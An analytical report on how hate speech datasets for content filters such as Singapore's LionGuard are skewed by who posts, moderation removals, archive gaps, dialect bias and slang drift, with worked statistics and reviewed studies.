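| Characteristic | Highest share using Reddit | Lowest share using Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 29: 40% | 65 and over: 6% |
| Education | College graduates: 36% | High school or less: 12% |
| Race or ethnicity | Asian: 43% | Hispanic: 19% |
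| Household income | $100,000 or more: 36% | Under $30,000: 16% |
| Party | Democrats and leaners: 32% | Republicans and leaners: 20% |
| Sex | Men: 27% | Women: 23% |

Men seem to outnumber women only slightly among Reddit's American users, but by more among frequent users. About 54% of all American users are male, assuming the country has about as many men as women, while Morning Consult (2025) found that men made up 63% of those who use Reddit at least several times a week. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different methods. The skew may be larger still among people who post, but both figures combine them with people who only read.

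These are American figures, and r/Singapore may differ. Much less information is available about HardwareZone's users. According to HardwareZone's *2024-2025 Annual Online Safety Report*, filed with Singapore's media regulator, the forum does not record where its users are, and its age check stores only whether someone is 18 or older. The report has no breakdown by sex or race.

Other sources give only indirect evidence about the board's membership. Rice Media's *The Perils of Pretty Privilege* calls Eat-Drink-Man-Woman the "crude cousin" of r/Singapore, which describes its tone. *The Role of Internet Consumption on the Witnessing of Online Harms* (2024), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, draws on a national survey in which men went online more often than women. A male majority on the board is therefore plausible, but outsiders can't measure the proportion of men,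 and the company may not be able to either.

A forum's text also over-represents whoever writes the most. HardwareZone removed notably less harmful content in the year to March 2025 than in its previous reporting period, which the company attributes to banning persistent offenders. If that is right, a fairly small group had been writing much of the harmful material. This is weak evidence, since the company doesn't publish how many harmful posts each account made. LionGuard's comments date from 2020 to 2023, when some of those people were presumably still posting.

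### When a filter learns the author or the topic

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 hateful comments, and one account wrote 600 of them, ending each with the same catchphrase. If the developers set aside a random 15% of the comments for testing, about 90 of the 150 hateful test comments will come from that account. A classifier can catch all 90 by recognising the catchphrase, so it can reach a recall of about 60% without learning anything about hate. Recognising the catchphrase won't help it detect hateful comments on another board where nobody uses the phrase.

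A classifier can learn to associate a topic with harm in the same way. Foo and Khoo's list for selecting threads included "indian" and "filipino". If unsafe comments are concentrated in threads about foreigners, a classifier may treat the word "filipino" as a sign of harm and block a question about where to buy Filipino food. This mistake would harm people in the group that the filter should protect.

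Researchers have known about these problems for years. In 2019, Arango, Pérez and Poblete warned that flawed validation makes hate speech detection look easier than it is, and Wiegand and colleagues described biases in the datasets. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the over-representation of certain topics and users among the field's known faults.

The usual precaution is to put all of an author's posts in either the training set or the test set, and to cap the number of posts per author. Keeping each thread within one set, as Foo and Khoo did, is not enough, because someone who posts in fifty threads can still appear in both.

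### Mistaking a dialect for abuse

Filters can also flag harmless speech as abusive because of its dialect. The best-known case is African American English. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that non-expert annotators were prone to label tweets in this dialect as abusive, and that classifiers trained on those labels reproduced the bias.

Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, compared a classifier's errors across dialects on a dataset of about 100,000 tweets that Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues published in 2018. A program estimated from the wording whether each tweet was in African American English or "white-aligned" English. The classifier's rate of false "abusive" flags was 8.9% for African American English and 4.5% for white-aligned English.

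Iftimie and Zinn then tried to remove the bias. They added a second classifier that predicted a tweet's dialect from the main model's internal representation, and they trained the main model to make those predictions less accurate. This changed almost nothing on their first training set. They then built a second set in which both dialects had the same mix of abusive, hateful and harmless tweets. With this set, one version of the method cut the gap in false "abusive" flags by about half, partly by raising the rate for white-aligned English from 4.9% to 5.9%. The rate for African American English fell from 10.7% to 8.6%.

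The true gap may be larger than these figures. Iftimie and Zinn counted errors against Founta and colleagues' labels, so if annotators had wrongly marked a harmless tweet as abusive, a classifier that flagged it was scored as correct. Tonneau and colleagues report that 48% of the crowdworkers who produced those labels were from Venezuela. Many of them may never have heard the dialect they were judging.

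Annotators who live in the same country as a post's writer may still read it unfairly. In a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, summarised in *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024), annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Using language models as annotators may only replace these biases with different ones. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2025), Giorgi, Cima and colleagues asked models to label posts as if they were people of particular backgrounds, and the models were also biased, but in different ways from the people they were imitating.

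Singlish carries a similar risk, since LionGuard counts even friendly swearing as toxic. To check whether the filter flags some ethnic groups' Singlish more than others', researchers would need texts whose writers had stated their ethnic background, and forum posts don't come with that information.

### Which countries and targets the datasets cover

Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages. They used location tags on tweets and the locations in users' profiles to estimate where the people who posted them lived, then compared this with where speakers of each language live worldwide.

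Richer countries were generally over-represented. In the English data, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada had too many authors, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan had too few. In the Spanish data, Spain and Chile were over-represented, and Colombia, Venezuela and Peru were under-represented. There are exceptions, such as Jordan, which dominates the Arabic data largely because the biggest Arabic dataset was designed to study Jordan.

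A deliberate choice like that does little damage if users know about it. The English datasets are worse in this respect, because none of those in the survey stated the origin of both the texts and the annotators. Without that information, a label is hard to interpret when a word's meaning depends on place. "Paki", for example, is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain.

These findings rest on partial data because Tonneau and colleagues could identify the author's location for only 8% of the English posts, compared with 52% of the Arabic ones. They expect Reddit to have the same problem but did not test this.

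Datasets also unevenly cover the fourth population, the people whom posts attack. Yu and colleagues reviewed 492 datasets published up to March 2022. Race was a named target in 38% of them, gender in 35%, religion in 32%, sexuality in 22% and political affiliation in 19%. Age, disability, social class and body image were rarely targets. Only one dataset was in Malay.

A dataset may not contain hate against the groups it names as targets. Yu and colleagues searched the hateful texts in 15 widely used English datasets for words associated with each group. Only three of the datasets were labelled or sampled for exactly the targets in their papers' definitions of hate. Even when a paper specified targets, a single category outside them could account for up to 16% of the texts. A filter advertised as detecting hate against women might therefore have been trained partly on attacks on left-wing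 politics.

The word search is crude. It picked the right target in about 68% of the cases that Yu and colleagues checked, and it found no target in 35% of the hateful texts. But coverage is also skewed when annotators use the better method of marking targets by hand. Giorgi and colleagues used a collection of 39,565 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube that had been marked this way. It contains about 67,600 records of a target's race and about 3,500 of a target's age.

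### HateDay: testing filters on random posts

Nearly all the scores so far come from texts that somebody selected because they were likely to be hateful. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested filters on randomly sampled tweets. They took all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, removed the retweets, and drew 20,000 for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and for each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), 240,000 in total. Three annotators read each tweet, and a majority decided whether it was hateful, merely offensive or neutral.

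On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, with rates from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. By contrast, 23.6% of the texts in Yu and colleagues' 15 datasets are labeled as hate.

HateDay then tested publicly available hate speech classifiers, Jigsaw's Perspective API, and two small general-purpose language models. Their mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck (the suite of short test sentences), 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on the random tweets.

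Part of this fall is due to the base rate, because the same filter has lower precision, and so lower average precision, where hateful texts are rarer. Random guessing would score about 0.7% on the tweets, so 9.4% is roughly 13 times the chance score. If the academic datasets have a base rate near 23.6%, a score of 40% is less than twice the chance score. The fall from 40% to 9.4% therefore exaggerates how much worse the filters perform on the tweets.

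But the low base rate can't explain how much hate the filters missed. Tonneau and colleagues found that in most languages and countries, the 1% of tweets that the best filter scored as most hateful contained only 20–40% of all hateful tweets. Where less than 1% of tweets are hateful, a perfect filter's top 1% would have contained all of them. To catch more than 80%, human moderators would have had to review at least a tenth of the day's tweets, or 5.1 million in English.

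Swearing caused many of the false alarms. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. These errors would matter less for a guardrail such as LionGuard, whose "toxic" category includes offensive text that isn't hateful.

The filters also seem to have been trained on data about the wrong targets. Political hate reached 66% of all hate in the German sample, and in two-thirds of the samples it was much more common than in academic datasets. Filters did better in places where the targets in existing datasets resembled the targets of actual hate (a correlation of 0.76), but their performance had no significant link with the amount of labelled data available. This suggests making datasets match the actual targets of hate before making them larger.

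That correlation is based on only twelve data points, though, and they differ in other ways too. India had the best score, at 42.9%, but it also had the highest rate of hate, which by itself raises average precision. Nigeria is a counterexample, with a score of 30.9% and a rate of just 0.3%. Some of the mismatch also comes from differing definitions. Tonneau and colleagues count "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, while a developer who doesn't treat party supporters as a protected group would call it an insult.

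HateDay covers a single day, and the Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets. The filters date from 2024 or earlier, and larger current models may do better. Twitter is also only a proxy for forums, which have long threads, regulars who know each other, and moderators with their own rules for each board. For this reason, neither the 0.7% nor the 9.4% can be applied to HardwareZone.

A forum version of HateDay would need people to label a random sample from a whole board. GovTech could approximate this by having people label a few thousand comments from each of LionGuard's two pools and weighting the results.

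### What a Reddit dataset misses in Singapore

*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (Ferrara, 2026) is a rare comparison of platforms within one country. Its corpus holds 31 million items from 2025, from public Facebook pages, subreddits and YouTube channels that mostly concern Singapore. Facebook supplied about 26.2 million comments, Reddit 3.5 million and YouTube 0.8 million.

A word search found 1.76 million comments that mention one of eleven groups, such as Muslims, migrant workers or mainland Chinese. After further filtering, a language model classified the remaining comments as hateful or not. A comment counted only if the model gave the same answer to two differently worded prompts.

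| Language | Items in the corpus | Share of items | Confirmed hateful comments | Share of hateful comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 28.6 million | 92% | 1,584 | 48% |
| Chinese | 1.62 million | 5% | 1,336 | 40% |
| Malay | 0.79 million | 3% | 403 | 12% |

The Chinese and Malay text is almost entirely on Facebook, while Reddit and YouTube are mostly English. So a dataset built from Reddit alone would contain almost nothing in the two languages that account for about half of the confirmed hate.

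The exact shares are uncertain. The model labelled the Chinese and Malay comments from machine translations, and its labels matched a human check less closely in Malay (a kappa of 0.65) than in English (1.00). Ferrara also warns against treating the totals as a measure of how much hate exists, because none of eight models exceeded a kappa of 0.42 against human labels on a set of 211 difficult comments. But even if the Chinese and Malay counts were double the true figures, those languages would still account for about 35% of the hate.

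The targets also differ by language. Hateful comments in English most often targeted Muslims, mainland Chinese and LGBTQ people. Those in Chinese centred on local and mainland Chinese, and those in Malay on religion and LGBTQ people. Conspiracy theories about the trade agreement with India that gave rise to the slur "ceca" appeared in 11% of hateful comments in English and 10% in Chinese, but only 3% in Malay. A filter that detects "ceca" well may therefore miss much of the hate that Malay speakers encounter in their own language.

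The audit also has gaps. It doesn't cover Tamil, the language in which LionGuard 2 did worst. It uses a hand-picked list of sources, mostly Facebook pages for news and community topics, and leaves out HardwareZone. The corpus holds no user identifiers, so nobody can tell how many people wrote the 403 hateful Malay comments.

### Can weighting repair the skew?

Survey researchers correct a skewed sample by giving some answers more weight than others. Suppose women write 20% of the posts on a forum but make up 50% of residents. Each post by a woman then gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5, and each post by a man gets 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. In a sample of 10,000 posts, the 2,000 by women now count as 5,000, and so do the 8,000 by men.

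The correction costs precision, because the result depends heavily on a small number of posts. A standard formula gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted posts that would yield an equally precise estimate:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² / (2,000 × 2.5² + 8,000 × 0.625²) = 100,000,000 / 15,625 = 6,400

So the developer has labelled 10,000 posts and gets the precision of 6,400. That loss is often acceptable, but it grows quickly as a group gets rarer in the posts. Malays are about 13% of residents. If they wrote only 1% of the posts, each of their 100 posts would need a weight of 13, and the effective sample would shrink to about 4,070. If one prolific person had written 40 of those 100 posts, that person's posts would make up 5% of the weighted dataset. Pew has the same problem in its surveys, and *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*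 (Gottfried and Park, 2025) describes how it trims the most extreme weights to limit the loss of precision.

Weighting cannot correct for a group that wrote no posts, because there are no posts to weight. It also assumes that women who post write much like women who don't, which is hard to believe on a board known for misogyny. Women who stay away because of the abuse would probably have described it differently from those who put up with it. Weighting also cannot recover posts that moderators deleted before collection. Paid recruits could fill some of the gaps, but they are a skewed sample too.

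Some harms hardly appear on public boards. The Sunlight poll of Singaporeans covered stalking, impersonation, threats and sexual harms, much of which presumably takes place in private messages. Gottfried and Park found that more American adults used WhatsApp (32%) than Reddit (26%) in 2025. Developers cannot learn what people send each other on WhatsApp by weighting Reddit posts differently.

Weighting the data to match the resident population makes sense for an opinion survey but may not for a filter, which has to recognise attacks on small groups. If the training examples were in proportion to the population, very few would be attacks on a minority of 1%. It seems more useful to make sure that each targeted group has enough examples, and to report the filter's scores separately by group and language.

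Finally, weighting requires knowing who wrote each post. Pew's respondents state their age, sex and education, but HardwareZone's users write under pseudonyms, so a developer would have to guess these traits from usernames or writing style. Suppose the guesses about sex are right 90% of the time, for men and women alike. In the example above, the developer would classify 26% of the posts as written by women, and almost a third of those would actually be by men. After weighting, women's posts would make up 36% instead of the intended 50%, and the developer would have no way of noticing the shortfall.

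Asking users directly would avoid the guesswork, but they may not want to answer. In January 2026 HardwareZone began asking members to confirm through Singpass, the national digital identity system, that they were adults. The Online Citizen's *HardwareZone’s Singpass age-verification move stirs privacy backlash amid broader online safety push* (2026) describes a forum poll in which 62% of 489 respondents did not intend to do so.

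## What does moderation remove before collection?

Forum moderators often remove the most toxic comments, and Foo and Khoo give this as one reason they found so few unsafe comments. A developer who copies a forum's public pages gets only the posts that nobody has removed, and the resulting distortion is called removal bias.

### Who removes posts, and when

Posts disappear in four main ways. Automatic filters remove some within seconds, and moderators remove others by hand. The platform suspends accounts and closes whole communities, and authors delete their own posts.

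Reddit reports that 154.2 million posts and comments were removed between July and December 2025, equal to about 7% of the 2.2 billion that users wrote in those months. Moderators removed over 81 million of them, 68.6% of those through automated tools such as AutoModerator, which applies rules written in advance. Reddit's staff removed some of the rest, and users deleted the others themselves.

The time of collection matters because these removals happen at different speeds. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, Reddit's systems now act on hate and violence in English text less than five seconds after detecting it. A program that copies new comments once a minute would miss much of that material. Moderators usually take longer, but most of their removals come within 24 hours (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms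 on Reddit*).

Reddit can ban a community years after its members post. The subreddit r/The_Donald supplied more of the removed comments in Chandrasekharan and Gilbert's dataset than any other community, but a developer collecting data from Reddit today would find none of its posts, harmful or harmless, because the subreddit is no longer on the site.

Moderation probably affected the two halves of LionGuard's dataset differently. The Reddit half came from Pushshift, whose copies may include comments that moderators later removed. If GovTech crawled HardwareZone after 2023, a comment from early 2020 had nearly four years to disappear, while one from December 2023 had perhaps only weeks. The older comments would then look cleaner than the newer ones even if people's behaviour hadn't changed.

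### How removal changes the harmful share

Let p be the base rate among posts as people write them. Let r1 be the share of harmful posts that disappear before collection and r0 the share of harmless posts that do. Of all the posts written, a fraction p(1 − r1) is harmful and survives, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − r0) is harmless and survives. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the harmful share among surviving posts:

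p(1 − r1) / [p(1 − r1) + (1 − p)(1 − r0)]

Suppose people write 10,000 posts, of which 5% are harmful, and moderation removes 60% of the harmful posts and 2% of the harmless ones. That leaves 200 harmful posts and 9,310 harmless ones. Harmful posts now make up 2.1% of the total (200 / 9,510), less than half their original share.

The bias depends on the difference between the two removal rates, r1 and r0. If they are equal, the harmful share stays the same no matter how many posts moderators remove.

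The 60% is only an illustration, and the measured rates are much lower. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) examined 97 of Reddit's most popular subreddits for violations of eight norms that nearly all of them enforce, such as those against bigotry and personal attacks. Classifiers picked out suspicious comments, and paid annotators checked a sample of them. Moderators had removed only 4.86% of the violating comments in 2016–17 and 10.54% in 2020.

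Violations made up 6.25% of the surviving comments in the first period and 4.28% in the second. Working backwards from the formula gives shares of at most about 6.5% and 4.8% before removal, so moderation barely changed how common violations were.

These figures may understate how much seriously harmful content moderators remove. The eight norms are broad, and one forbids telling other people they are too sensitive. Foo and Khoo were describing the most toxic comments, which moderators are presumably quicker to remove. The study also left out r/The_Donald and two other banned communities. Without a removal rate for HardwareZone, it's hard to tell whether LionGuard's dataset lost a trivial amount of harmful content or most of it.

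### The harm that survives

A developer who knew r1 and r0 could correct the count of harmful posts, but moderation also changes the mix of those posts. In 2016–17, moderators removed 34.5% of comments with pornographic links but only 4.1% of misogynistic or vulgar comments. If people had posted 100 of each, about 65 comments with pornographic links and 96 misogynistic or vulgar comments would have remained.

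Harmful content is more likely to escape moderation if it uses coded language. AutoModerator relies largely on matching patterns in the text, so it will miss a coded word such as "ceca" unless a moderator has added it to the rules. People may also word their attacks to avoid attention. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, found that moderators removed harassment later in a conversation than hate speech, and they suspect that people make harassment less overt to delay moderation.

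Park, Seering and Bernstein found that surviving violations were easier to read and more emotional than removed comments, which is some evidence against the idea that surviving violations use coded language. But the comparison is loose, because moderators had removed comments for all kinds of reasons, including breaches of rules specific to one community.

The harm that a developer finds on a forum also depends partly on what its moderators tolerate or don't have time to remove. Violations made up 0.9% of surviving comments on r/AskHistorians and 14.5% on r/politics. A subreddit's topic explains part of such differences, and subreddits with more moderators per comment also tended to have fewer surviving violations.

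If moderators remove blatant abuse before the data is collected, a filter trained on that data could see few examples of it, even though the filter's users may well send it. The first LionGuard did badly on plain hateful sentences, and moderation may be one reason its training data contained so few of them.

### What disappeared from Twitter

The most detailed measurements come from Twitter. In *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, Elmas (2023) took an Internet Archive collection of 1% of all tweets, copied as people posted them, and tried to collect the same tweets again through Twitter's official interface in October 2021. He could retrieve 61% of a control sample of 3.48 million tweets from 2020, but only 15% of tweets about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. In January 2021, Twitter had suspended 70,000 accounts that promoted QAnon.

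On most controversial topics, hateful tweets survived at about the same rate as the rest, so the hateful share hardly changed. In the QAnon data, it rose by 5.4 percentage points. The clearest loss of hateful tweets was on less controversial topics. Of the tweets about the iPhone, 69% survived overall but only 56% of the hateful ones did, which cut the hateful share by about a fifth.

The way Twitter enforced its rules may explain this pattern. Across the datasets for which Elmas had reasons for the missing tweets, account suspensions caused 54% of the losses and users' deletions 34%. A suspension removes everything a person wrote, including harmless tweets, so it raises r0 as well as r1. Forum moderators more often remove single comments, so Elmas's result may not apply to forums.

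The content changed even where the share of hateful tweets didn't. Many of the missing QAnon tweets carried supporters' slogans, while the surviving ones more often contained the phrase "conspiracy theory". A classifier trained on the survivors would learn mostly how people criticise QAnon. Elmas also re-collected a set of tweets from 2018 and 2019 about immigration. Only 45.6% of the tweets portraying immigrants as threats survived, compared with 65.5% of those portraying them as victims.

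Elmas used the Perspective API to identify hate, but it misses many coded insults, so his figures can't show how quickly those disappear.

### Recovering removed comments

Researchers have built datasets of removed comments by copying them before moderators act. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert did this between May 2016 and March 2017. Their program saved every comment from Reddit's public stream to a log, then requested each one again by its identifier after 24 hours. If a moderator had removed the comment, Reddit returned a marker instead of the text, and the program used the identifier to recover the original from the log.

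The researchers collected 4,605,947 removed comments in ten months. Moderators told them that removing a comment sometimes automatically removes all its replies, including those that broke no rule, so they discarded about 1.05 million replies. They also discarded about 100,000 AutoModerator warnings and all comments from subreddits that were not mainly in English. Excluding those subreddits makes the data less useful for studying local harms in non-English-speaking communities. The published collection contains 2.8 million comments from 100 subreddits.

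The method misses anything that disappears before the program can copy it or that moderators remove after the first day. It also leaves out comments deleted by their authors, which Reddit marks differently.

Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues built their dataset, NormVio, by searching for public replies in which moderators explained a removal and cited the rule, then looking in Pushshift for the comment that had prompted each reply. They recovered about 20,000 removed comments but couldn't find another 21,000, slightly more than half of the total, most likely because moderators or their bots had removed them before Pushshift made its copy. Unlike Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, who had kept their own log from the start, the NormVio team depended on someone else's archive.

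After a removed comment's text is gone, moderators' replies can still show who posted it and when it was removed. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) uses these replies to reconstruct 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025, and separates replies by bots from those posted under moderators' personal accounts. This method only captures removals that moderators explained. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset about the effects of moderation, leaves out removed posts because they are inaccessible. It instead uses comments from the affected subreddits before and after a wave of removals.

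### Gaps in archives, and datasets that shrink

Archives also lose posts through technical failures. Reddit numbers its comments in sequence, so Gaffney and Matias (2018), in *Caveat emptor, computational social science*, could look for missing numbers in the Reddit archive behind Pushshift. Up to February 2016, at most 943,755 comments (0.043%) and 1.5 million submissions (0.65%) were missing. Sixteen months later, about 36 million comments and 28 million submissions were missing.

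Gaps in an archive's sequence of comments are separate from removal bias. When a moderator or author had removed a comment before the archive collected it, Reddit returned an empty record, which the archive kept. An archive can therefore have a record for every comment and still lack the text of many.

The missing posts cluster in particular periods and communities. Gaffney and Matias consider this a serious problem for studies of users' histories but a minor one for machine learning, where researchers rarely make claims about all of Reddit's users. The problem does seem minor for training a filter, but a gap could matter if it fell in a week of unusual hostility.

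Filling a gap in a dataset later reintroduces removal bias, because only comments still on the site can be recovered. Pushshift stopped collecting comments from 25 to 27 January 2021, during the surge in GameStop's share price. *From Reddit to Wall Street* (2021) describes how researchers retrieved 322,773 missing comments from Reddit itself.

An archive can miss posts because of when it collects them, even if it works as planned. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) presents posts from 4chan, an anonymous board whose threads soon expire. Its crawler checked for active threads every five minutes but saved a thread only after it had become inactive, so it presumably missed posts that moderators deleted before then. The dataset is missing another 22 days of posts because the crawler failed.

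Some archived comments have text but no author. About 25% of comments in the Reddit archive came from deleted accounts, according to *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), and a placeholder replaces the username. Without usernames, developers can't rule out that the same person's comments appear in both the training set and the test set.

Datasets can also shrink after publication. Platforms often forbid researchers to share the texts of posts, so researchers publish only the posts' identifiers, and anyone who wants to use the dataset has to download the texts again. Elmas could recover less than half of each Twitter dataset from 2016. Two teams that download the same list of identifiers a year apart may therefore train and test on different texts, and their scores are not strictly comparable.

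The damage is sometimes small. Elmas cites a 2018 study by Arkaitz Zubiaga of 30 Twitter datasets about particular events. On average, about 80% of the tweets were still available, and the remaining text was largely representative of the original. But some of those events, such as the Super Bowl, were not very controversial.

NormVio is also published as identifiers, partly so that a comment deleted from Pushshift at its author's request would disappear from the dataset too. Users were meant to fetch the texts through Pushshift's interface. *Are Online Sports Fan Communities Becoming More Offensive?* (2025) notes that this interface has been practically inaccessible since 2023. Users now need a copy of the archive instead.

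### Are removals free labels?

Moderators have already judged millions of comments, but their decisions don't reliably separate harmful comments from harmless ones. Moderators enforce their community's rules, many of which have nothing to do with harm. Only 55% of the removed comments in NormVio broke rules against incivility or hate speech. Others were off topic, badly formatted or spam. Van der Sar reports in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that Reddit also removed 258,855 items for copyright reasons in the first half of 2026.

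Moderators also remove criticism of themselves. In 16% of the subreddits in *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), moderators removed more than 90% of the comments containing the word "mod". Classifiers trained on removals flagged even neutral sentences containing the word. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert found that moderators also removed opposing views about Donald Trump, so supporting him could count as a violation on one subreddit and opposing him could count as one on another.

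The "harmless" labels have a different problem, because moderators miss many violations. Park, Seering and Bernstein estimate that about 4–6% of the comments left up on popular subreddits were violations, and all of these would be mislabelled as harmless.

Removals also depend on policies and tools that change. In January 2025, Meta announced steps to allow more speech and make fewer enforcement mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The same post might therefore be labeled harmful in 2024 data and harmless in 2025 data. A filter trained on a bot's removal decisions partly learns to copy the bot. Android Authority reports that Reddit's new Rules Hub lets moderators have a language model remove posts without human intervention, so some future labels will be a model's predictions.

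Removals work better for finding comments that may be violations than for labelling them. Park, Seering and Bernstein trained a separate classifier on the removals from each of 97 subreddits and flagged any comment that at least 80 of the classifiers would have removed. Only about one in five flagged comments was a violation, compared with about 1% of unflagged comments. People still made the final decision, but they had to read far fewer comments to find the violations.

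### What each remedy can recover

| Remedy | Filter removals | Moderators' later removals | Posts lost to bans | Authors' deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live collection | Few | Most texts | Texts copied before the ban | Texts, but keeping them may break the rules |
| Partnership with moderators | Texts, if the tools keep them | Texts and perhaps reasons | Only what the moderators saved | Probably few |
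| Removal logs without texts | Counts, if the log includes them | Counts and perhaps reasons | Counts, if the log includes them | Usually none |

Live collection recovers the most text. A developer could copy new comments every few minutes, check them again after a day and a month, and record which ones had disappeared. This can't recover comments removed before collection began, so a team starting today would need years to match the period that LionGuard covers. Live collection will also capture less as filters get faster. For now, harmful posts in Malay or Tamil may stay up longer than those in English, because Reddit's fastest enforcement started with English. Reddit forbids apps to keep posts that their authors have deleted, and keeping them also raises a question of consent.

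Moderators can sometimes see what their filters caught. Rules Hub, for example, keeps logs they can check to see why the system acted. Moderators can also explain which removals were about harm or formatting, and which local words made them suspicious. But a partnership with moderators covers only the communities that agree to it, and moderators who are proud of their work may be more willing to share it than those who neglect their boards. For a local dataset, a partnership with one large forum could still be more useful than scraping a dozen smaller ones.

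Platforms' published moderation logs often contain only totals. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, reports 1,507 deleted posts and 1,289 hidden ones on its own forum in 2025. Jodel's *July 2025* (2026) covers a local community app in Saudi Arabia and lists 475,876 enforcements for discrimination and violence in six months, with an average resolution time of 31 minutes. That total excludes actions by automated models, so it can't be used to calculate the full removal rate.

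A developer can still use removal totals to correct the estimated share of harmful comments if the totals separate removals for harm from other removals. Suppose a forum has 951,000 surviving comments, and people label a random sample and find that 2.1% are harmful, which implies about 20,000 harmful comments. If the log lists 30,000 removals for harm and 19,000 for other reasons, users originally wrote about 50,000 harmful comments out of a million, or 5%. The developer would then know how many harmful comments were missing from the dataset, but would still not have the removed comments to train on.

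## How quickly does slang make a dataset out of date?

The newest comments in LionGuard's dataset date from 2023, so a filter trained on them gets no examples of slang that Singaporeans have coined since. Slang drift happens when the words that carry harmful meanings, or the ways people use them, change over time. How much it reduces a filter's performance seems to vary a lot between datasets. In one set of tests, a filter's F1 score fell by almost nothing on a dataset covering ten days and by about 0.17 on one covering 33 months, but the drop was also very small on a Chinese dataset covering eight years.

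### How harmful language changes

New words are the simplest kind of drift. The insult "ceca" comes from the name of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, so training data from before the agreement can't contain it.

Old words can also gain a hateful sense. "Gammon" means ham in Britain, but it has become an insult for red-faced, mostly older men on the political right. The word's usual topic and tone changed along with its meaning (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025, *Hatevolution*). Sometimes people create a new sense on purpose. In 2016, 4chan users replaced slurs with the names of technology companies, so that "Google" stood for a slur against Black people (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025, *Evolving Hate Speech Online*).

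Slurs can also lose their hostile meaning when the people they target reclaim them. Many Black Americans use the n-word among themselves as a term of friendship, but it remains a slur when others aim it at them. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested nine systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, which members of the affected communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. No system's agreement with the majority label exceeded 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, and the guardrail WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. The systems, which included GPT-4o and LlamaGuard 3, were fairly old. The annotators also had an advantage because their instructions asked them to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which a filter usually can't know.

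People also alter spellings to get past filters. *CIBuzzBench* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "4000+", which in Mandarin sounds like a curse wishing death on someone's whole family. Simpler alterations drop a vowel or add a full stop, as in "nas.ty". These spellings can change quickly, because blocking one gives people a reason to invent another.

The targets of abuse can change even when the insults stay the same. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 video doctored to show an Al Jazeera journalist naked in a jacuzzi, which set off a wave of hateful messages about the supposed incident. Earlier training data would have given a filter no basis for connecting jacuzzis with abuse.

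### HALTT: nineteen words with two meanings

Words that gain a hateful sense usually keep their harmless one, which makes them hard to put on a word list. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, built a small English lexicon of such words. They started with more than 20,000 candidates and narrowed them down in stages:

| Step | Words left |
|---|---|
| Merge nine existing lists of offensive words | 21,263 |
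| Keep singular forms of at least four letters that have a structured Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Keep words that have a harmless and a derogatory sense and occur in both old and modern text | 2,503 |
| Show a small language model only the definitions, and ask whether they include an offensive and a harmless sense | 522 |
| Ask two larger models to judge the words first as a linguist of the early 20th century and then as a modern one, and keep those whose verdict changes | 23 |
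| Check the remaining words by hand | 19 |

The old text came from American newspapers printed between 1770 and 1964, and the modern text from posts written between 2001 and 2024, mostly on extremist forums. In the fourth step, Franzese and colleagues hid the word so that the model couldn't rely on how the word is regarded today.

One of the nineteen words is "curry", which is both a dish and a slur for South Asians. A word list that omits it will miss the slur, but including it will also flag any curry recipes posted on the Eat-Drink-Man-Woman board.

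A list of slang keywords can flag far more false alarms than real cases. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) looked at 5,895 tweets containing "smack", which can mean heroin. Only 28 were about opioids, so flagging every tweet with the word would have been wrong more than 99% of the time.

The choice of these nineteen words is partly luck. In the fifth step, the lists from any two runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20%, so Franzese and colleagues pooled ten runs of each model and kept the words that both models had found. The prompt for the early 20th-century linguist also gave "snowflake" and "retarded" as examples of words that weren't offensive, and both ended up in the lexicon.

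All nineteen words moved from harmless to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since newspapers rarely printed slurs and so would seldom show one becoming harmless. The sources also have a gap between 1964 and 2001, so HALTT can't show how quickly any of the words changed.

### Why random splits hide drift

Developers usually test a filter on a random part of the dataset, which hides the effect of changing slang. Suppose a new slur appears in 100 comments, all from the last two months of a dataset. If a developer sets aside a random 15% of the data for testing, about 85 of the comments go into training and 15 into the test. The filter learns the slur from the 85 and catches most of the 15, so it scores well. After release, though, people will use slurs that weren't in its training data.

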